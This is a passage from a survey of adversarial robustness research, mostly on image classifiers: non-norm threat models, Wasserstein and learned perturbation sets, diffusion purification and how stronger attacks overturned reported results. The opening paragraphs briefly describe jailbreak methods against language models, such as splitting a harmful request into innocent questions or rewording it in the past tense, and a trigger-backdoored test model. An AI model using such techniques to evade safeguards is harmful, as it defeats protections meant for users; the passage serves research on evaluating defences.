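They argue that an attacker can split a harmful request into innocent questions, in reply to others who expect jailbreaks to be easier to stop than adversarial images because the model only has to avoid certain outputs in every context. They also doubt that newer models' greater resistance shows much, since these models may fail less often on average but do little better in the worst case. They agree that layers of filters around a model protect users, but point out that outsiders have difficulty testing complicated and secret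 systems.

In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) propose narrower problems of this kind. Researchers could test whether an attack makes a model use slurs, which are far easier to detect than harm in general. Or they could train a model to withhold a key unless the prompt contains a hidden trigger. The trigger guarantees that a successful attack exists, and anyone can check whether a program has found it.

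Some researchers concede that mathematically defined problems may come to differ from real threats. For example, people discovered that rewording a request in the past tense defeats many language models' safeguards, a weakness that automatic attacks had missed.

### Working to the target

When the target is fixed, researchers may improve their scores without improving anything else. Schwinn and colleagues attribute much of the slow progress in defending image classifiers to a narrow pursuit of benchmark numbers without rigorous evaluation. Yet they recommend public leaderboards for language models, because a shared test with open code makes weak evaluations easier to expose.

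A defence can adapt to the attack used to test it or to the set of images the threat model allows, and these problems need different remedies. MeanSparse, intentionally or not, looked more robust under AutoAttack than it was. The leaderboard could correct this error because the stated set had not changed and a better attack found misclassified images in it that AutoAttack had missed. RobustBench's maintainers ask outsiders for adaptive attacks to catch such errors.

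Attacks from the same set of perturbations cannot reveal that a defence works only against that set. Croce and colleagues found, somewhat reassuringly, that networks with higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 also tended to be more accurate, and more robust at the same radius, on similar pictures from other sources. Many of them also coped better than ordinary networks with noise, blur and other common kinds of image damage. But nobody had optimised that damage to fool the network, and the attacks on the new pictures used the same norm ball.

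A defence's results against one set of allowed changes may not hold for another. *Adversarial Frontiers* found that rankings change with the radius, and Schwinn and colleagues cite image defences that did well inside a norm ball but failed against colour changes, weather or a printed patch. Croce and colleagues warn that a good score on their benchmark does not guarantee safety in deployment. Another benchmark, OODRobustBench, therefore tests robustness on other image datasets and against six kinds of attack that a network's designers did not prepare for, including colour changes and ℓ∞ attacks with a larger radius.

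## Threat models that are not norm balls

Tilting a camera by a few degrees doesn't change what the photograph shows, but it changes many pixel values by far more than 8/255, so no norm ball of the usual size around the original contains the tilted picture. Researchers have therefore defined other perturbation sets for such changes. For each set, we can ask whether its images keep their true class, and how a program checks membership, searches the set and bounds the classifier's margin over it.

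### Rotations and translations

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, let the attacker rotate a picture by up to 30° and shift it by about 10% of its size in each direction, which is 3 pixels on CIFAR-10. If θ is the angle and a and b are the shifts, a pixel at (u, v), measured from the centre, moves to

u′ = u·cos θ − v·sin θ + a

v′ = u·sin θ + v·cos θ + b.

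The new positions usually fall between pixels, so the program interpolates, and it fills empty space at the edges with black. S(x) contains every picture that a permitted choice of the three numbers produces. It is not convex, because the average of two rotated copies shows both copies overlaid, which no rotation produces.

Membership is easy to check if the attacker submits the three numbers that define the transformation along with the picture. A program confirms that each number is within its limits, repeats the transformation and compares the result with the submitted picture. Projection is just as simple, because it only clips each number to its range.

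Gradient-based search works poorly on this set. The table shows the percentage of CIFAR-10 test images that each of three networks classified correctly. The grid combines 5 horizontal shifts, 5 vertical shifts and 31 rotation angles, which gives 775 versions of each image.

| Attack | Ordinary training | ℓ∞ adversarial training | Training on random rotations and shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.6 | 80.2 | 90.0 |
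| Gradient attack, 200 steps | 62.7 | 33.2 | 85.9 |
| Worst of 10 random choices | 20.1 | 19.4 | 79.9 |
| Grid search | 2.8 | 6.0 | 58.9 |

On the ordinary network, a gradient attack with 200 steps lowered accuracy slightly less than a single random transformation, which left 60.9% of images correctly classified. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against the angle and the shift and found many peaks, most of them low, whereas Mądry and colleagues had found peaks of nearly equal height in an ℓ∞ ball. Anyone who used only the gradient attack would have overstated the ordinary network's robust accuracy by about 60 percentage points, even with the correct set of allowed transformations.

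Grid search is practical only because the set has so few parameters. With ten parameters and ten values for each, the grid would have ten billion points. Grid search also proves nothing about images between the grid points, and those points are 2° and 1.5 pixels apart. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) reports only slightly lower accuracy with a finer grid of 7,500 transformations, so the coarser grid probably misses few errors.

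A certificate has to cover those gaps. Interval bound propagation (IBP) would do badly if it started from a range for each pixel value, because a one-pixel shift can turn a pixel beside a sharp edge from black to white. A verifier could instead treat the transformation as an extra layer in front of the network. The input would then be three numbers instead of 3,072, and the verifier could split their ranges into small pieces.

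Because grid search is too slow for training, Engstrom and colleagues tried ten random transformations of each training image and trained on the worst, which took about six times as long as ordinary training. This raised accuracy under grid search to 69.2% on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, accuracy reached 52.8%, compared with 32.9% for training on random transformations and 31.4% for ordinary training.

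Robustness in a norm ball gave little protection against rotations and shifts. On MNIST, ℓ∞ adversarial training lowered accuracy under a grid search over rotations and shifts to 1.2%, from 26.0% for an ordinary network. Combining norm-bounded perturbations with rotations and shifts reduced accuracy by roughly the sum of their separate effects.

### Wasserstein balls

Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*, measure a change by how far brightness has to move. Their threat model treats the brightness of each pixel as a quantity of material and asks for the cheapest way to rearrange one picture into the other. A transport plan Π lists the amount Π_ij that moves from pixel i to pixel j, at a cost C_ij equal to the distance between them. The Wasserstein distance is the cost of the cheapest plan:

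W(x, x′) = min over Π ≥ 0 of Σ Π_ij C_ij,

where the amounts leaving each pixel add up to its brightness in x, and the amounts arriving add up to its brightness in x′. If the total brightness is 1, a radius of 0.1 allows the attacker to move 10% of it by one pixel, or 5% by two pixels.

A Wasserstein ball limits how much brightness moves and how far, so it contains changes that an ℓ∞ ball excludes, such as a bright spot moving to the next pixel. A ball with a radius below 1 still excludes some simple movements, such as shifting a whole handwritten digit by one pixel. That shift has a Wasserstein distance of exactly 1, because all of the brightness moves one pixel in the same direction.

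Checking whether an image belongs to the set requires solving a linear programme. One colour channel of a CIFAR-10 picture has 1,024 pixels, so a full transport plan has over a million entries. Wong and colleagues reduced this to about 25,600 by letting pixel mass move only within a 5 × 5 neighbourhood.

Exact projection seemed too slow to repeat at every step of an attack. Adding a term that favours spread-out plans allows the projection problem to be solved with a version of the Sinkhorn iteration, a fast method that rescales the rows and columns of a table in turn until they have the right sums. The result lies inside the ball but is not the nearest point. The attack reduced an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 94.7% to 3% at a radius of 0.1. An adversarially trained network kept 76% accuracy at the same radius.

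### What the inexact projection hid

Wu, Wang and Yu (2020), in *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks*, tested the approximate Sinkhorn projection on two random vectors 0.797 apart. Projecting one onto a ball of radius 0.5 around the other should give a point at a distance of exactly 0.5 from the centre. The Sinkhorn method instead gave distances between 0.267 and 0.437, depending on the weight of the added term. With a radius of 1, the vector was already inside the ball and should not have moved, but the method moved it to a distance of 0.555 or less. Reducing the weight further caused numerical errors.

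The exact method works on the transport plan instead of the image. It subtracts λ·C_ij from each entry, which shrinks the entries for long moves the most. It then adjusts each row to make its entries nonnegative and sum to the pixel's brightness, using the same kind of sorting step as projection onto an ℓ1 ball. It finds λ by bisection, raising it if the plan's transport cost is still above the limit and lowering it otherwise.

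At a radius of 0.005, a CIFAR-10 network kept 65.6% accuracy under the older attack but 3.4% under an attack with exact projection. This gap of 62 percentage points is far larger than the five points Croce and Hein found between two ℓ1 attacks. Wu and colleagues also built an attack that needs no projection. At each step, it finds the permitted plan that would raise the loss most if the loss were linear, and moves part of the way towards it. Each step stays within the permitted set because any mixture of two permitted plans is also permitted.

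The 2019 attack had other weaknesses besides projection. In *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses*, Hu, Salman and colleagues (2020) attacked the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with larger steps in a better direction. When the radius multiplied by the number of pixels was 100, the network kept 82% accuracy under the old attack, 55% with larger steps and 20% with both changes. Most of the robustness reported in 2019 therefore came from the old attack's failure to find adversarial images.

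They also found a flaw in the definition, which rescaled every picture to a total brightness of 1 before measuring the distance, so a dimmed copy was at distance zero from the original. Dividing every pixel value by 30 made the MNIST network misclassify 86% of the test images without using any of the attacker's budget. The set of allowed pictures was exactly defined, but it contained nearly black pictures that nobody had meant to include.

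Clipping to the pixel range also caused a problem, because it can increase an image's Wasserstein distance from x, whereas it never takes an image further from x in a norm ball. The old attack often used less than half of its budget, so this rarely mattered. With stronger attacks, the clipped images exceeded the budget by 50% on average and sometimes by more than 200%. Hu and colleagues therefore redefined the set of allowed images to require a distance of at most ε, the same total brightness as x, and values within the pixel range. Their projection enforces the pixel range directly instead of clipping afterwards.

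Bounding a network's output over this set is harder than searching the set for adversarial examples. Wong and colleagues showed that finding the minimum of a linear score over a Wasserstein ball is much like projecting onto it, so part of the convex method for provable defences carries over. But that method also needs a range for the input of every ReLU, and it computes those ranges from the ranges of the pixels. An average pixel holds about a thousandth of a CIFAR-10 channel's brightness, so an attacker with a radius of 0.1 can move all of it to a neighbouring pixel, or do the reverse. Nearly every pixel can reach its minimum or maximum through some change within that radius, which makes the resulting ranges too wide to prove anything. This obstacle applies to methods based on intervals but does not rule out those based on noise, such as randomised smoothing.

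### Perceptual distances

A more direct way to allow changes that people overlook is to measure how similar two images look. Neural perceptual distances do this by comparing the internal representations that a trained network computes for the two images. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, 2025) discusses several threat models of this kind, including one that Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi proposed in 2021 to defend against attacks not used in training. DreamSim, a more recent distance, was tuned on many human judgements of similarity.

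Checking whether an image is in the perceptual set takes little work, since a program runs the network on both images and compares the distance with a threshold. But the set is not convex, and Muthukumar and colleagues note that projection onto it is only approximate and usually slow. In the Wasserstein case, an exact method eventually showed that attacks using approximate projection were weak. A perceptual set has no exact projection to compare against, so the same weakness could be harder to detect.

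The distance can be attacked too, because a neural network computes it. An attacker could search for a picture that looks different to people but has a small computed distance from the original. A program would accept the new picture as a member of the set even if its true class had changed. A certificate would also have to account for both networks, because it must bound the classifier's margin over a region that the other network defines.

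### Learning a set from pairs of pictures

Wong and Kolter learn the set from pairs of pictures, each consisting of an original x and an altered version x̃, such as the same scene under another lamp. From these pairs they train a generator g(z, x), a network that takes the original and a list of numbers z, called the code, and produces an altered picture. Different codes produce different alterations. The learned set is

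S(x) = { g(z, x) : ‖z‖₂ ≤ ε }.

The norm ball now constrains the code z instead of the pixels. Projection is therefore the ordinary ℓ2 rule applied to z, and the only addition to PGD is backpropagation through the generator. As with rotations, it is easy to check that an image is allowed if the attacker supplies the code. If the attacker submits only the image, the program has to search for a code that reproduces it, and a failed search does not prove that none exists.

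Wong and Kolter define two properties of a good learned set. A set has the *necessary subset* property for a pair if it contains a picture within a small distance of the real altered version x̃, so an attacker searching the set can find a close approximation to that change. The *sufficient likelihood* property requires that codes drawn at random from the ball give the real altered picture a high enough average probability, which makes the samples useful as extra training data.

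The generator is part of a conditional variational autoencoder. During training, one network takes both pictures and outputs a range of likely codes, while another does the same from the original alone. The training objective rewards the generator for reproducing x̃ and penalises differences between the two ranges. Wong and Kolter proved that doing well on this objective gives both properties, but the guarantee for random samples is much weaker because its bound grows exponentially with the radius and with the difference between the two ranges.

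Neither theorem limits what else the set contains. A generator can be accurate for nearly all codes and still produce a very different picture for one code in between, and Wong and Kolter give a simple function that behaves this way. An attack searches for such exceptions. The method does not guarantee that every picture in the set keeps its true class.

### Blur, fog and other corruptions

Their first large experiment used a collection of CIFAR-10 pictures with common kinds of damage. They chose twelve kinds, including blur, snow, fog and heavy JPEG compression, all at the highest severity, which gave 600,000 training pairs. They set the radius to 28, the length of the longest code that any held-out pair needed.

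They tested networks at radii of 2.7, 3.9 and 10.2, large enough to contain the codes of a quarter, half and three quarters of the real corruptions. The table gives the percentage of test images classified correctly, with the last three columns showing accuracy under a PGD attack on the codes.

| Training | Clean | Corrupted | Radius 2.7 | Radius 3.9 | Radius 10.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2 | 67.0 | 20.1 | 17.8 | 10.1 |
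| Adversarial, ℓ∞ ball | 89.7 | 71.2 | 60.2 | 50.7 | 23.6 |
| On the corrupted pictures | 90.6 | 87.7 | 42.4 | 37.2 | 17.8 |
| On random samples from the learned set | 94.5 | 90.5 | 68.6 | 63.3 | 43.4 |
| Adversarial, learned set | 94.6 | 90.3 | 72.1 | 66.1 | 55.6 |

At the two smaller radii, most of the benefit comes from the learned set, since training on random samples from it works nearly as well as adversarial training. At radius 10.2, adversarial training is 12 points better. Unlike ℓ∞ training, it barely lowers clean accuracy. On three corruptions absent from the generator's training data, the adversarially trained network scored 89.9%, compared with 85.0% for a network trained directly on the corrupted pictures.

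The accuracies under attack are upper bounds, because they come from a single attack method run for 50 steps. For rotations, a gradient search over the parameters missed most of the adversarial images. A code has hundreds of numbers, which is too many to check the result with a grid search.

Randomised smoothing also carries over, with noise added to the code instead of the pixels. Wong and Kolter certified 66.1% of test images at a radius of 2.7 with one noise level, and 39.4% at 3.9 with a larger one. They certified none at 10.2. The radius can be interpreted to some extent, because different corruptions need codes of different lengths. A radius of 3.9 covers most of the defocus blur and JPEG compression, but even a radius of 5 leaves out fog, frost and snow.

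### What a certificate says about real lighting

The other large experiment used photographs of about a thousand scenes, each taken under 25 lighting conditions. The task was to label every pixel with its material, such as fabric or plastic, so accuracy is the share of pixels labelled correctly. The radius of 17 covers the codes of all lighting changes in the validation data, and a radius of 7.35 covers half.

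| Training | Real lighting changes | Attack, radius 7.35 | Attack, radius 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed lighting direction | 37.2 | 26.3 | 14.9 |
| On all the real photographs | 45.2 | 38.0 | 27.1 |
| On random samples from the learned set | 41.5 | 35.5 | 24.7 |
| Adversarial, learned set | 41.7 | 39.4 | 35.4 |

Adversarial training helped most at the full radius, but it scored 3.5 points lower on real photographs than ordinary training on them. At that radius, the attack also began to cast dark shadows that obscured objects, so some of the remaining errors may be on pixels whose material a person could no longer recognise.

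Using smoothing, Wong and Kolter certified 12.4% of pixels at a radius of 7.35. Apart from a small chance of sampling error, no code within that radius can change the vote on those pixels. This guarantee covers images produced by the generator and does not directly extend to photographs taken under a real lamp.

A photograph taken under new light is usually close to some picture in the set but may not be in it. On the test scenes, the average squared error between the photograph and that picture was 0.006. The certificate does not cover this difference, and adversarial examples exploit small differences. The error was also measured under the same kinds of lighting as in the training data, so we can infer little from it about coloured street lamps or sunlight through a blind. Half of the lighting changes in the data also need codes longer than 7.35.

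A smoothing certificate for a generator g also does not, by itself, settle how a deployed system classifies an altered photograph x′. In a norm ball, adding noise to a submitted image x + δ gives x + δ + noise, which is what the smoothing theorem covers. A generator need not combine changes in this way. The certificate covers votes over g(z + noise, x), which start from the original photograph x. The deployed system has only x′, so it takes votes over g(noise, x′), and the result can differ from the certified one.

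Despite these gaps, the certificate rules out every failure within a rich, searchable family of lighting changes, which testing on 25 lamps cannot do. But the theorem covers only that family, and the link between the family and real light is based on measurements.

### Sets shaped by the other classes

Muthukumar and colleagues require every picture allowed by the threat model to keep its true class. A norm ball limits the size of a change regardless of its direction. In their example, a photograph of rose hips remains recognisable after heavy noise, motion blur or a change of colour saturation, each with an ℓ∞ size of 240/255. A change of the same size towards a picture of something else turns the photograph into a picture of that other thing. Any ℓ∞ ball large enough to include the harmless changes therefore also includes the harmful one.

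Their measure, called projected displacement, depends on how far a perturbation moves the image towards pictures of other classes. Let x̃ be a training picture from another class and u the direction from x to x̃, scaled to length 1. The threat of a perturbation δ is

threat(x, δ) = max over x̃ of δ·u / (½‖x̃ − x‖₂),

with negative values counted as zero. A threat of 1 means that δ has moved the image halfway towards one of the other pictures. A short calculation shows that the threat is at most 1 exactly when x + δ is at least as close to x as to every x̃. The set is therefore the region around x in which x is the nearest of these pictures, much like the nearest-class rule that Yang and colleagues used to prove that a robust classifier exists.

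The ImageNet version uses 50 representative pictures from each class, so the set is an intersection of nearly 50,000 half-spaces. Checking membership takes one dot product for each half-space. The set is convex, and a program can project onto it exactly with an iterative method, or approximately by scaling the perturbation δ down until its threat is small enough.

Muthukumar and colleagues proved that an exact version of this measure, which would require knowing the true class of every possible image, never admits an image of another class at a threshold of 1. The practical version relies on a sample of training images, and the factor of one half is a rule of thumb. On ImageNet, the practical version separated class-changing perturbations from most common corruptions about as well as DreamSim, without needing a network trained on human judgements.

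They also tested published robust networks against attackers who had to keep both the ℓ∞ size and the threat at or below 16/255. The best network's accuracy rose from 25% under the ℓ∞ limit alone to 32% under both, and another's rose from 4% to 17%. Accuracy could not have fallen, because the new set lies inside the old one. The size of the rise is less reliable, because the researchers ran AutoAttack on the ℓ∞ ball and projected the images onto the smaller set only at the end. Shirian and colleagues found that the same shortcut roughly halved one attack's success rate. Muthukumar and colleagues acknowledge that attacks adapted to the new set would often give lower accuracies.

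They offer no certificates, and interval methods would again struggle. Changing one pixel value from 0 to 1 moves an image a distance of only 1, while two ImageNet pictures are typically many times further apart. At a threshold of 1, almost any pixel could therefore take any value on its own. Adding an ℓ∞ limit gives each pixel a useful range again, but it is the same range as in the ℓ∞ ball, so the new measure would not improve the certificate. The set also depends on the true class of x, which is unknown when the system is deployed.

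### When preprocessing changes the set

Preprocessing can turn a norm ball into a different set before it reaches the network. Subtracting a fixed mean and dividing by a fixed standard deviation only shifts and rescales the ball, but some systems compute these numbers from each input. *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* (Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues, 2026) studies one such system outside image classification, a neural network that helps operators at CERN's Large Hadron Collider align the bent crystals that steer stray particles out of the beam. The network classifies short recordings from two radiation sensors.

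The software normalises each recording to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then adds zeros at the start to reach a fixed length. Normalisation turns the recording (1, 2, 3) into (−1, 0, 1). If an attack changes the last normalised value to 1.1, the mean is no longer 0, so no recording could have produced this input. Fink and colleagues proved that every ℓ∞ ball around a normalised recording, however small, contains such impossible points.

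The researchers' own threat model limits the noise in the original signal, with one part shared by both sensors and a smaller part separate for each. The network had 79.4% robust accuracy against an attack restricted to this set, but 9.5% against a standard attack on an ℓ∞ ball around the normalised input. When the researchers converted the standard attack's results back into signals and discarded the invalid ones, the figure rose to 76.7%. This may still be slightly too low, because the check they describe covers the padding and each sensor's limit, but not whether the sensors share their noise.

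Standard attack software can search the right set if the preprocessing and the noise model are added as a layer in front of the network. Training against this attack raised robust accuracy from 79.4% to 86.2%, with no loss of accuracy on clean recordings. Formal verification is harder because the layer computes a mean, a variance, a square root and a division from the input itself, and proving anything about the system in use requires a sound bound on each of these operations.

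## Defences built without a stated threat model

Wong and Kolter wrote that the main defences "require" a mathematically defined perturbation set. Researchers may need such a set to build a defence, prove something about it, or evaluate it, but a defence that needs one for one purpose does not necessarily need it for the others. They have tried to do without a defined set in several ways, including a theory of learning against an unknown set and a contest that used human judges instead of a formula.

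### Learning against an unknown set

Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*, ask whether an algorithm can learn a robust classifier when nobody tells it what S(x) contains. Their learner gets ordinary labelled examples, and it can find out about the set only through attacks. They study three kinds of access:

- A perfect attack oracle takes a classifier and a labelled image. It either confirms that the classifier is correct on all of S(x) or returns an image from S(x) that the classifier gets wrong.
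- An imperfect attack is a fixed program, such as PGD, that may miss some errors.
- A live attacker submits altered images to the classifier in use. The learner finds out the true label after each one and can then update the classifier.

The theory uses a limit on how many mistakes a learner can make instead of explicit knowledge of the set. Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "day" if its average brightness is above some cutoff, and one of 1,024 possible cutoffs is always right. A learner that uses the middle remaining cutoff eliminates at least half of the candidates with every mistake, so it makes at most ten. The Littlestone dimension of a family of classifiers is the largest number of mistakes that an opponent can force on the best possible learner, which is ten in this example. This dimension doesn't depend on S(x), because the limit holds for any sequence of images.

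The simplest algorithm in the paper queries the oracle on each training image. Whenever the oracle returns a misclassified image, the learner updates the classifier on that image, using the original's label. The algorithm stops after a full pass in which the oracle returns no misclassified images. Montasser and colleagues prove that, with enough training images, the final classifier is very likely to be robust on new images too. The proof assumes that some classifier in the family is correct on every allowed image, though other versions of the algorithm don't need this assumption.

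| Access | What the theory guarantees | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect oracle | Few errors anywhere in the sets around new images | Someone to program the set into the oracle |
| Fixed imperfect attack | Few errors on new images altered by the same attack | The same attack in use as in training |
| Live attacker | A limit on the total number of successful attacks | The true label after each attack |

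If the brightness cutoff can be any real number, the Littlestone dimension is infinite and there is no limit on the number of mistakes. Montasser and colleagues prove that a perfect oracle is then not enough for a learner who doesn't know the set, even with unlimited clean images. In their proof, an opponent picks one of many possible sets at random, and the learner has to use queries to work out which. A learner who knows the set explicitly can learn the same family from a limited number of examples.

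Because computers store numbers with finite precision, the limit on mistakes is finite, but it is too large to be useful. A two-class network with a million 32-bit weights has at most 2^32,000,000 versions, so a procedure that halves the candidates after each mistake could make up to 32 million mistakes. Nobody could run that procedure on a real network, and Montasser and colleagues acknowledge that their methods may not be easy to implement.

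They also acknowledge that a programmer still has to specify the set inside a perfect oracle. The closest practical equivalent to such an oracle is a complete verifier, which takes the set as part of its input file. Using an oracle therefore moves the set out of the training program, but someone must still define it. This has some practical value, since a designer can change the threat model by swapping oracles, or cover several sets by calling one oracle for each.

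The live attacker is a better counterexample to the claim. The learner can build a classifier without anyone writing down the set of images the attacker can submit, even if that set is as vague as "images indistinguishable to the human eye". The theorem still limits the number of successful attacks over the system's lifetime, provided that some classifier in the family is correct on every image in the set. Some proofs about robustness therefore do not need an explicit set. But this proof does not show that the classifier is safe on any particular image, or what its robust accuracy is today.

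### Cleaning images with a diffusion model

Purification leaves the classifier alone and tries to remove the attack from the image first. The best-known method is DiffPure, which Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*. It uses a diffusion model, a network that generates pictures by removing noise step by step. DiffPure works as follows:

1. Shrink the submitted image x′ slightly and add Gaussian noise, giving √α·x′ + √(1 − α)·noise. The number α falls from 1 towards 0 as the designer chooses a higher noise level, t.
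2. Run the diffusion model from noise level t back to zero, which produces a clean-looking picture.
3. Pass that picture to an ordinary classifier.

At t = 0.1, the noise level used on CIFAR-10 against ℓ∞ attacks, the noise has a standard deviation of roughly 40 on the 0–255 pixel scale, about five times the attacker's limit of 8. It should therefore mask the perturbation while leaving the main shapes visible. The diffusion model is trained only on clean images with noise added, and the classifier is a standard one, so neither is trained on attacks.

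Nie and colleagues prove that the distributions of clean and attacked images become more alike as noise increases, but this does not certify the classifier's answer on any individual image. They also bound the distance between the purified image and the clean one. This bound equals the size of the attacker's perturbation at diffusion time t = 0, when the method does nothing, and grows with t. It therefore cannot show that purification helps.

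In its first reported results, DiffPure scored 70.64% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at the usual ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, compared with 65.24% for the best adversarially trained network of the same architecture without additional data. At an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, it scored 78.58%. Nie and colleagues also compared it with networks trained against one kind of attack and tested against others. The table gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 images classified correctly, and the last column is for an attack that warps the picture.

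| Defence | ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ2, 1 | Warping, 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, ℓ∞ | 49.0 | 19.2 | 4.8 |
| Adversarial training, ℓ2 | 39.5 | 47.8 | 7.8 |
| Adversarial training, warping | 0.1 | 0.2 | 53.9 |
| DiffPure | 70.0 | 70.9 | 55.0 |

If these figures were right, a defence built without a set would beat each of the others on its own set.

The designer still has to choose t, and the best choice depends on the attack. Nie and colleagues used 0.1 for ℓ∞ and 0.075 for ℓ2, and found 0.15 best against warping. They also warn that DiffPure cannot handle changes of colour. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, point out that such settings cannot be properly validated without adversarial examples. The noise level therefore acts as a rough, unstated threat model, because it suits perturbations small and fine-grained enough for the noise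 to cover. A later purifier, *PurSAMERE* (2026), makes this connection explicit by setting its purification budget at two to three times the attacker's ℓ2 budget.

### What stronger attacks found

A white-box attacker needs the gradient of the loss through every denoising step, and storing all those steps takes a lot of memory. Nie and colleagues saved memory with the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second equation numerically, but numerical errors can make that gradient inaccurate. Lee and Kim instead computed gradients through a version of the purification with fewer steps. With this attack, DiffPure's accuracy fell to 46.84%, and the accuracy of GDMP, a related purifier, fell from 75.59% to 24.06%.

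*DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) and *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (Du, Hill and Cai, 2026) later made exact gradients practical to compute by saving only the intermediate images and recomputing each step when needed. All the results below are for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The classifiers and test samples differ between results, so gaps of a few points mean little.

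| Evaluation | Gradient | How the defence's answer counts | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | Adjoint method | One purification | 70.64 |
| Lee and Kim | Shortened purification | One purification | 46.84 |
| Kassis and colleagues | Exact | One purification | 48.05 |
| Du and colleagues | Exact | Average over 50 purifications | 42.75 |
| Kassis and colleagues | Exact | Majority vote over 10 | 39.45 |
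| Kassis and colleagues | Exact | Wrong if any of 10 is wrong | 17.19 |

The last row differs so much because DiffPure adds fresh noise each time and can give different answers to the same image. If one purification leads to an error 10% of the time, an attacker who submits the image ten times has a 65% chance of at least one success. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argue in *DiffHammer* that testing a single purification understates this risk. A limit of ten attempts might be realistic for a login system that then blocks the user, but Kassis and colleagues note that someone sending spam can try as often as they like. The threat model for a randomised defence therefore has to state the number of attempts as well as the allowed images.

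An evaluation can also be too harsh. Du and colleagues warn that a test can count a chance failure as a successful attack if it stops the first time a random purification fails. They save the attacked images and test them again with fresh noise, so their 42.75% is the most useful single figure for a defence that averages its answers. This is close to the 44.04% of Mądry's 2018 network and far below the 73.71% that adversarial training had reached by 2024. Purification's original lead came from weak attacks. It still helps, since an undefended network scores close to zero, and it reduces clean accuracy less than adversarial training does.

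The underlying mistake was to treat the diffusion model as a fixed filter when it is also a neural network. Kassis and colleagues argue that an attacker with correct gradients can steer it towards images that the classifier gets wrong. A newer purifier, MimicDiffusion, starts from pure noise and uses the submitted image only as guidance. Its designers reported about 92% robust accuracy, but they left the guidance out when computing gradients. When the gradients included it, accuracy under a majority vote fell to 25.78% on one classifier and 27.73% on another. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) adds that purification seldom restores the response to the clean image, and more often smooths the perturbation into a consistent direction.

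All these attacks stayed inside a norm ball, so they did not test the claim that purification resists unforeseen attacks. Kassis and colleagues tested it with changes that vary smoothly across neighbouring pixels, which the noise added during purification masks less well than pixel-by-pixel changes. Each pixel gets its own adjustable blurring filter, and the attacker optimises the filters together with a direct change to the image. Even with a majority vote, DiffPure's accuracy fell to about 3% on CIFAR-10 and zero on ImageNet. Switching to an adversarially trained classifier did not help.

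To count this as a failure, Kassis and colleagues had to define the set of images an attacker could use. They required the attacked image to stay within 0.05 of the original under LPIPS, a perceptual distance, and took the threshold from earlier work. They explain that with a looser threshold, visibly altered pictures could count as successful attacks. *TARO* (2026) reports a purifier that remains substantially more robust to this attack, under which two standard purifiers scored 0.0%. Given how earlier purifiers fared, other teams need to test that result with attacks designed for the new purifier.

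Researchers still test purifiers against stated limits in new settings. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) does so on web pages shown to AI agents, with attacks limited to a set number of pixel levels. Running the attack for longer on 20 pages lowered one purifier's accuracy by a further 15 percentage points, so even a careful evaluation can stop too soon.

DiffPure is thus an example of training without a defined set of allowed perturbations, although the attack influenced the choice of noise level. The results for and against its robustness are all stated for defined sets. A designer can also certify a purifier with randomised smoothing, but as Kassis and colleagues note, the guarantee covers only small ℓ2 perturbations.

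### Testing with attacks that the designer has not seen

A defence meant for unknown attacks needs a test that its designer did not prepare for. ImageNet-UA, which Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, uses six attacks and asks designers not to train on any of them:

- ℓ1 perturbations.
- Elastic warping, which moves each pixel by a limited amount along a smoothed field of arrows.
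- JPEG changes, which alter the frequency coefficients of the compressed image within an ℓ∞ ball.
- Fog, in which the attacker chooses the parameters of a program that draws fog.
- Snow, in which the attacker chooses the brightness and direction of the flakes.
- Gabor noise, a striped texture whose orientation and other parameters the attacker chooses.

Kang and colleagues test each attack at six values of its size parameter ε. The smallest values barely reduce the accuracy of a network trained against the attack. The largest is the value at which that network's accuracy falls below 25%, or at which the images start to confuse people. Testing several sizes matters because a network trained against ℓ2 attacks seemed to resist small elastic warps but failed on large ones.

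The score for one attack A is

score(A) = 100 × (sum of the network's accuracies at the six sizes) / (sum of the best accuracies from adversarial training against A).

A score of 50 means that the network kept half as much accuracy as networks trained against that attack. To compute the denominator, Kang and colleagues had to run adversarial training against each attack, so the attacks are "unforeseen" only to the designer of the defence being tested.

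Forty-eight networks were trained on 100 of the ImageNet classes. The table shows some of the results, with radii given for pixel values between 0 and 1. Clean accuracy is a percentage, and the other columns are scores.

| Training | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞ score | ℓ2 score | Mean score, six unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7 | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| ℓ∞, 4/255 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
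| ℓ∞, 16/255 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
| ℓ∞, 32/255 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
| ℓ2, 9.4 | 76.8 | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |

Raising the ℓ∞ training radius from 4/255 to 16/255 improved the ℓ∞ score by 17 points but lowered the mean score on unforeseen attacks by almost five points. A designer who compared only ℓ∞ scores would have chosen the network that did worse on unforeseen attacks.

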